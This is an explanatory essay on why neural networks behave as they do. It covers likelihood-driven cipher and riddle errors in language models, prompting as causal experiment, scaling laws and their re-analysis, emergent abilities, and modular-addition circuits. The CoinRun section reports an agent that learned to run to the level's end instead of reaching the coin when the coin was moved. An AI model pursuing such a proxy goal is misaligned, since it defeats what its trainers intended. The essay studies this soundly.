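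Knowing the training task was a good guide to the overall pattern of errors, but not to every error. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Likely inputs improved accuracy only sometimes, and in two counting tests they slightly reduced it. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", a much more common word. They think the instructions, which were about ciphers, influenced the answer.

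### Does the effect survive in reasoning models?

These claims were about which problems are harder for language models, not about what they can never do. The team used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with rewards to reason in writing before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on this model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

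The accuracy of o1 on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 throughout, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. On all four tasks that varied the answer's likelihood, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 had scored 76% at joining the first letters of words and 3% at joining the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. This was partly because the tests were too easy for o1. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words beginning with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

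Later reasoning models do even better. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on all 25 possible shifts. When simply asked to reason, the model decoded 94% to 98% of seven-letter words, depending on the reasoning setting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers in 100 to 100 in 100.

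These results show that the models can now handle rare shifts and letter counting. They don't show whether likelihood still matters, because Chen and colleagues used only likely words and the counting test did not vary likelihood. Any effect would also be hard to detect in a model that scores 99%.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared real words with nonsense. GPT-4o decoded every text of real words with a shift of 3, but only 28% of the nonsense texts. With a shift of 9, the figures were 68% and 32%. Of the two early reasoning models they also tested, QwQ-32B often used up its token limit questioning decoded texts because they were nonsense. DeepSeek-R1, which they could test on only one nonsense string, decoded it correctly after a long chain of reasoning with repeated objections that the result made no sense in English. It then failed in all five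 attempts to encode the string. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the cipher effect in late-2026 models is uncertain.

A related error is easier to find in newer models, at least with reasoning switched off. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 30 pairs of original and altered riddles. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

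The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A model was more likely to solve the riddles it could recite, but also more likely to get their altered versions wrong. In Bayesian terms, a memorised answer has a very high prior, and a changed word is often too little evidence to overturn it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in all eleven models it tested on altered logic puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports average accuracy of 0.96 on standard probability problems and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Accuracy generally fell less for models that reasoned explicitly. Counterintuitive problems may also be harder for reasons other than memorisation.

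The prior can also override what is on a page. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected".

### What the explanation leaves out

This kind of explanation helps researchers decide what to test. Someone checking a cipher decoder would naturally encode ordinary sentences, and so would miss that it fails on improbable ones. McCoy's team knew to test improbable sentences because they had considered what the model was trained to do, and they didn't need access to its weights.

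Predicting a model's errors from what it was trained to do leaves open which of several internal processes causes them. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possibilities for o1. Its bias towards likely output might arise whenever it generates text, including its hidden reasoning, or when it in effect chooses between lines of reasoning and favours those that end in a plausible answer. Either process would produce more errors on unlikely answers.

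GPT-4o has trouble with nonsense words. Musawi and Lu think this is because the model has memorised the encoded forms of common words, but a general bias towards likely text would also explain most of their results. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which tested models on linguistic puzzles with altered clues, also leaves the cause of some errors unclear. When a model's answer contradicted the clues, the model could have memorised a solution or guessed from better-known languages.

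Researchers can estimate a model's prior from its answers. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model consistently gave some shifts higher probability than others, in its own pattern. The researchers stress that this prior summarises behaviour and is not an object stored in the network, so finding it doesn't show which weights to change.

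The purpose explanation also does not settle whether different training would remove the errors. Training for reasoning made o1 more accurate but did not remove the effect of likelihood. This may be because o1 was probably also trained extensively on next-word prediction. Testing that explanation would require training otherwise similar models with and without the suspected cause, which is very expensive for large language models but easy for small game-playing networks.

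### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching the coin, and trained it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

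The trainer's purpose, the training objective and the goal suggested by the agent's behaviour all differ here. The trainer wanted an agent that gets the coin wherever it is. The objective was the reward the agent earned on the training levels. The agent's behaviour suggests a goal of getting to the right-hand end. On every training level, getting the coin and going right led to the same place and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the first over the second.

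Griffiths and colleagues point out that many solutions fit any set of training data, and that the learner's biases select one. A learner told only that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, by continuing along the number line. Another might guess "3,4 -> 3", because it reuses a character from the example.

Predictions based only on a system's purpose can be wrong. Someone who knew only the reward in CoinRun would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin, but it learned to go right. Studying the training levels too could have revealed that possibility, but not which behavior the agent would learn. Language models also differ in their errors on the altered riddles, even though all nine were trained partly on next-word prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the riddles literally, while more than a third of the answers from each of the other eight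 models still assumed a trick.

Langosco's team could also change the training, and when they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This is direct evidence of how changing the training affects behavior, which the tests on GPT-4 and o1 could not provide. It still doesn't show how the agent's network represents the coin or the end of the level.

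### Are prompts already causal experiments?

Moving the coin changed only the agent's input, and it separated two goals that had looked identical. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that a carefully controlled change of prompt does the same for a language model. They regard changing a prompt and ablating an attention head as causal interventions at different levels of the system. Prompting also works on models of any size, including those with private weights, and it often finds behaviour that others later explain by studying the model's internals. For example, researchers had noticed models copying repeated text before they described induction heads.

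By Woodward's definition they are right, provided the claim is about the effect of the prompt on the output. One experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* shows how informative changing the prompt can be. The two models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both did much better when the prompt began by mentioning the conversion. However, a control prompt that began by saying only that the task was to return an answer based on an input also improved accuracy. That opening sentence added no information, so part of the benefit may have come from having an extra sentence.

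The experiment also shows the limits of the method. Mentioning temperature might help a model use a general procedure it has already learned, or recall memorised pairs of temperatures. The researchers tried to exclude memorised pairs by using numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which rarely appear in web text as temperatures. They still could not rule out memory because they had no access to the training data.

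Prompts can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that behave alike in one test, although the usual objection to relying on prompts is that they cannot separate mechanisms with the same outputs. Suppose one cipher decoder shifts each letter, makes occasional slips, and then picks the likeliest word close to the result. Another has a stored list of common words in their encoded forms and guesses at everything else. Both do better on likely answers, so comparing likely and unlikely answers won't distinguish them. Testing them on a common word in a shift that is missing from the stored list can, because the first decoder will usually succeed and the second will have to guess.

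The objection is too strong if it means that behaviour never reveals mechanism. It holds fully only when two mechanisms agree on every possible input, including the probabilities they give to each answer. Even then, they may respond differently to ablation or further training, which can matter to someone who wants to repair the model. In practice, the objection also applies when some prompt would separate the two mechanisms but nobody has thought of it. Holtzman and Tan concede that internal methods are better at detecting small differences in processing, such as those between networks that add numbers in different ways.

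Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found real cases of similar errors with different causes. They studied five models that read printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters in the text, all five models transcribed the page less faithfully than traditional text-recognition software. The errors often looked alike, but a token-by-token analysis showed that some depended on the image much more than others. Attempts to correct the models while they were running often helped in one language and hurt in the other.

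## Scaling laws: accurate predictions without a mechanism

McCoy and colleagues could predict which answers a language model would be less likely to get right, but not how much better a larger model would do. Scaling laws forecast that improvement by relating a model's loss at the end of training to its size and the amount of training text. Developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

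The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the predicted loss, averaged over tokens. *N* is the number of parameters (also called weights), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. *A* and α determine how much a limited model size adds to the loss and how fast that addition shrinks as the model grows. *B* and β do the same for a limited amount of text.

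Hoffmann and colleagues had no theory that gave them the five constants, so they estimated them from experiments:

1. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each final loss.
2. They searched for the constants that brought the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss. They scored the errors with a function called the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit.
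3. Such a search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants to *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values we can compare two models that took about the same amount of computing to train, Gopher and the later Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained to test their conclusions.

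| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| *E* | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| *A*/*N*^α | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| *B*/*D*^β | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss, *L* | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The formula predicts that the smaller model will do better, because Gopher's shortage of training text hurts it more than its size helps. The predicted difference of 0.026 means Chinchilla should typically give the correct token a probability about 2.6% higher than Gopher does. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This comparison tested the forecast, but only in a limited way, because Hoffmann and colleagues had just two comparable runs at that scale and had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates.

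### Why two teams found different laws

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported that loss falls as a power of model size (*N*), data or computing, as long as the other two are not limiting it. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, so doubling a model's size reduced it by about 5%. The internal layout had little effect on loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

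The teams disagreed about how to divide additional computing between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of computing, so a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model and text should each grow about threefold. By this standard, the largest models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

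Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training step size changes over a run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and correcting one thing at a time. They found three other causes. Kaplan's team had omitted the last layer when counting computation, used an unsuitable warm-up (the opening period when steps gradually get larger), and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. With these corrected, the result agreed closely with Hoffmann's, and the schedule turned out not to be essential.

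None of these three causes appears in either formula. Kaplan's power laws fitted Kaplan's runs very well, but no one could have told from that fit that different training settings would have given a different exponent.

Hoffmann's third estimate, based on the formula above, had a separate problem. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and the published constants fitted these points badly. One reason was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early.

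The early stop also produced implausibly precise results. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the third estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The error mattered for planning as well. For Gopher's compute budget, the original fit gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, while the corrected constants give about 72 billion, close to the size Hoffmann's team chose based on all three methods.

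The main recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately distorted the model sizes used in the analysis and found that the key results withstood sizable changes, though systematic errors affected them most.

### Forecasts far beyond the data

Some extrapolations have been very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data and predicted the loss of five larger models to within one percent. The larger models were trained with up to 113 times as much compute.

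Delphi, a series of 88 language-model runs that share one recipe, is a harder case. *Meta Models* (2026) used the 81 smaller runs to forecast the loss of the seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. A formula of Hoffmann's type missed by 0.149 on average, almost six times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, although the loss here was measured on different text. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018. The best forecast came from a neural network that learned to correct the formula's errors, and it missed by 0.009 on average.

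A formula can fit its data well and still extrapolate badly, because different constants can fit about equally well but give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest budget in the data, the fits' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor searches for the constants caused part of the difference, but on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of about 75. They therefore recommend reporting the full range of predictions from all the good fits, and provide an algorithm guaranteed to find it.

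The formula is also still open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares rival formulas on the same training runs with the same fitting procedure, so any difference in accuracy comes from the formula.

### When smooth loss hides a jump

A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020, using the analogy of economic growth, which can be smooth overall without indicating the particular inventions behind it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

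Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the argument, a score such as *x*^*n* seems to jump when one has only a few points on the curve, while a linear score would not.

Suppose an answer is *n* tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If a test counts only answers that are right in full, the expected score is *p*^*n*. The loss per token is *l* = −ln *p*, so the score is also *e*^(−*nl*). Let *n* be 10, and suppose that the loss on these tokens halves with every tenfold increase in computing:

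| Computing | Loss per token, *l* | Per-token accuracy, *p* | Exact match, *p*^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss follows a power law throughout. But on a test of 200 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right and the next about four. A researcher with only those two models might think the ability was missing, but could have forecast the rest of the table by measuring *p*.

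The jump can still matter. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so exact match is sometimes the right score. The example also assumes that *p* rises smoothly, and researchers have to check this for each task.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports evidence that, on some tasks, abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss has fallen to a certain point, even when they are measured with continuous scores. The paper also argues that some continuous scores measure the wrong thing. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears to be an improvement,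 even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise lists tasks where jumps remain after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives a different explanation, by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt).

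The 2023 reply explains many of the jumps but not all of them, and how many depends partly on what counts as a jump. It did change how researchers make forecasts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models that score zero part of the solution as a hint. Their accuracy then varies predictably with both model size and the amount of help. The researchers fit one law to all the hint levels and use it to predict how accurate larger models will be with no hint.

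### A mechanics of learning

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. They hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying the scaling laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026, revised November 2026) that such a theory is now emerging. They call it learning mechanics and point to five bodies of work.

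One consists of simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. In a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that training can learn each pattern in the data independently. If a pattern has strength *a* in the data and strength *u* in the network, *u* grows at a rate proportional to *u*(*a* − *u*). It therefore stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at *a*, and the strongest patterns rise first. With thousands of patterns of different strengths, the total loss could fall smoothly even though the network learns each one in a step. (Real networks can also generalise suddenly during training, as a later section describes for networks that add.)

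Theorists studying what happens as networks become infinitely wide have also found two kinds of training, called lazy and rich. In lazy training, the weights barely move, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In rich training, the neurons come to respond to particular features of the data. Simon and colleagues show both in the same network of 200 neurons by changing only a number that multiplies the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the right directions, and with 30 they hardly move. The loss falls in the lazy case too, so you can't tell from a falling loss whether a network has learned any features.

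The third group of results, empirical laws, includes scaling laws and a regularity in how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. On a simple loss ½*hx*², where *h* is the curvature, one training step of size η turns *x* into (1 − η*h*)*x*. If η is 0.01 and *h* is 250, *x* becomes −1.5*x*, and every further step overshoots by more. This happens whenever *h* is above 2/η, which is 200 here. When researchers train ordinary networks on all the data at every step, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops climbing, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

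The fourth body of work concerns hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. It has had the clearest practical success. A set of rules called µP keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as networks get wider, so developers can find that rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The fifth covers behaviour that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Evidence that networks converge on similar internal representations is weaker because it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

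Nearly all of this is about averages over many weights, examples or training runs. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect the first two fields to help each other. Theorists could work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features are directions in a network's activations, and interpretability researchers could find phenomena for theorists to explain.

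They also compare the three fields to Marr's three levels. The comparison is loose because learning mechanics mostly describes training and, by design, leaves out the details that distinguish one trained network from another.

Sceptics object that theorists have been trying for decades, and that the systems they understand are very primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that the field has far more people and experimental evidence than before, and that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. µP supports the second point. But one success doesn't show that theories of separate components will combine into a single theory, and much of the other work explains effects that engineers had already found. People could also find good learning-rate rules by experiment or with much simpler mathematics.

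In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen counts scaling laws and infinite-width theories among the few frameworks that extrapolate meaningfully. Nguyen contrasts them with gravity, which explains both falling objects on Earth and the orbit of the Moon. Most predictions about networks hold only in settings very similar to the ones they came from. Nguyen also thinks the success of scaling has reduced the need for explanations, since developers can keep improving their models without them.

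### Where the exponents come from

A theory of scaling laws should predict the exponents before anyone trains a model. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) report the first theory to do this for modern language models when the amount of training text is the limit. They use two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer.

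A simplified argument shows how two such measurements can determine an exponent. Suppose correlations between tokens at distance *n* fall as *n*^−*b*, and the uncertainty that context beyond *n* tokens could still remove falls as *n*^−*c*. Estimating the correlations from *D* tokens gives a random error of about *D*^(−1/2), so they are too small to detect beyond a distance of about *D*^(1/(2*b*)). A model that can use only that much context has an excess loss proportional to *D*^(−*c*/(2*b*)). If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, the exponent is 0.2.

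Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents of models they trained separately on children's stories and Wikipedia text. It does not cover the effect of model size. Simon and colleagues regard the formula as progress, but still list predicting exponents in general as an open problem, because architecture and optimiser may also matter.

Other researchers look for the source in power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how far such theories represent what happens with natural language. Another possible source is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features must overlap and interfere with one another. For random directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*, so such interference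 would shrink as a power of the network's width.

Neither theory gives a full mechanism. Cagnetta's theory is causal in Woodward's sense, since it implies that training on text with different correlations would change the exponent. But it describes properties of the text and no parts of the network, so it can't explain how a model uses context. Superposition comes closer to a mechanism, because researchers can measure overlap inside a network and try to change it. But it would explain only why the average loss falls at a certain rate, not how a network produces any particular answer.

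### Planning with a scaling law

A law that describes without explaining, like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, can be very useful. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of the re-analysis, notes that Hoffmann's formula works for any combination of model size and amount of training text, including combinations that don't give the lowest loss for the training budget. Developers often want one of these because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 30% more computing, but each token it produced would take roughly half as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to use.

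Such estimates are most reliable within the range of model sizes and amounts of text used in the fit, and with the same training recipe. Outside that range, nothing in the formula shows whether it still holds. For instance, all of Hoffmann's runs used less than one full pass through the text, so the fit contains no evidence about what happens when developers run out of text and repeat it. Occasionally two laws contradict each other, which shows that at least one must fail. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their laws would cross at around a trillion parameters, beyond which one predicted a lower loss than the other allowed.

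An accurate prediction of the loss can also leave important behavior unpredicted. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the toxicity of 25,000 unprompted texts from Chinchilla. The average was 0.087, close to Gopher's 0.081, although Chinchilla was the better language model. Rare failures are even harder to detect from the loss. If an unusual kind of text raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.00001, about a thousandth of the error in the best Delphi forecast.

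## Networks that add: one task, several mechanisms

Scaling laws don't identify mechanisms, but researchers have worked out the mechanisms of some very small networks in great detail. Many of these networks do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count restarts after 12. In general, (*a* + *b*) mod *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*.

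Researchers train such a network only on these sums, so they know its task and every correct answer. But it could get those answers in many ways. It could store them in a table, for example, or add normally and subtract *p* when the total is too large.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it could not have relied on a stored table. The researchers concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

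At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and uses them in three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of the angles for *a* and *b*.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They rely on school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
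3. The last weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*, and add up the results for several frequencies.

The score, or logit, for *c* is therefore roughly

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

with a different weight on each frequency. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

Here is 3 + 6 with *p* = 7 and frequencies 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the angle of 3 is 154.3° and the angle of 6 is 308.6°. They add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The first identity gives the same result from cosines and sines: (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) is about −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. The scores are:

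| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because numbers close together on one circle are further apart on the other. Using several frequencies matters even more when *p* is 113, because a single one would give a lead of about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

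### Checking the formula against the network

Nanda's team began with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies for *p* = 113, only six were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of those. The attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is only a correlation.

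The researchers then compared the formula with the network's weights, activations and logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the weights from the neurons to the logits. Along those ten directions, the trigonometric identities explained over 90% of the variance in the neuron activations. The complete formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

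Ablation provided the causal evidence. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the rest was noise, because removing a useful part of the mechanism should have increased the loss. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

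One part of the mechanism remained unexplained. Neurons add their inputs and don't multiply them, so it isn't obvious how a layer of them could compute the products in the identities. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described what the neurons produced but not how. In Craver's terms, "the neurons compute the identity" was a filler term. The 2024 paper explains this step for closely related networks by treating the layer as a form of numerical integration. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to approximately the area under the curve.

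### How the mechanism forms during training

Judging only by its answers, the network learned to add suddenly. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the finished mechanism to define two measures of progress, which they calculated at earlier points in the training run. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. It stays low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

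| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation mechanism formed over about 8,000 epochs, while training and test scores hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Memorisation and rotation both solve the training pairs, but rotation needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

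This explains how the network's method developed as well as how it works, and it improves the purpose explanation. Someone who knew only that training rewarded correct sums could not have said why memorisation gave way to rotation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes later work by Varma and colleagues that treats the two methods as competing circuits. Their account correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network goes back to memorising when researchers continue its training on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement is only partial.

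However, researchers could calculate these measures only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares this kind of research to embryology and reviews similar work on language models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that every model with more than one layer suddenly got better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, at the same time as its induction heads formed.

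The fact that waves can represent modular addition also doesn't explain why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the waves from the training data by working out which statistics of the data dominate the early weight updates in a two-layer network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished mechanism.

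### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the network could produce a different method. They called Nanda's method the clock and the new one the pizza.

The clock and pizza methods both start with two points on a circle. The clock method adds their angles, while the pizza method takes their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line, much like identifying a slice of pizza.

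The halfway point has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In the formula for the pizza's score, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

Σₖ |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The factor is 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and close to zero when they are nearly opposite. In the example with *p* = 7, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2. The correct answer then scores 1.12 and its closest rival 0.36, so the large factor on the second circle makes up for the small one on the first. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the correct score is 2.00. The clock gives the correct answer a score of 2.00 for both sums.

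Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They compared two networks with *p* = 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both inputs the same attention weight. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near zero if the correct answer's score depends only on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

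They had a plausible explanation for this. The clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two neurons can easily compute. If *x* is −3, one neuron outputs 0, the other outputs 3, and their sum is |*x*|. When the team gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply. Some networks near the boundary may have used both.

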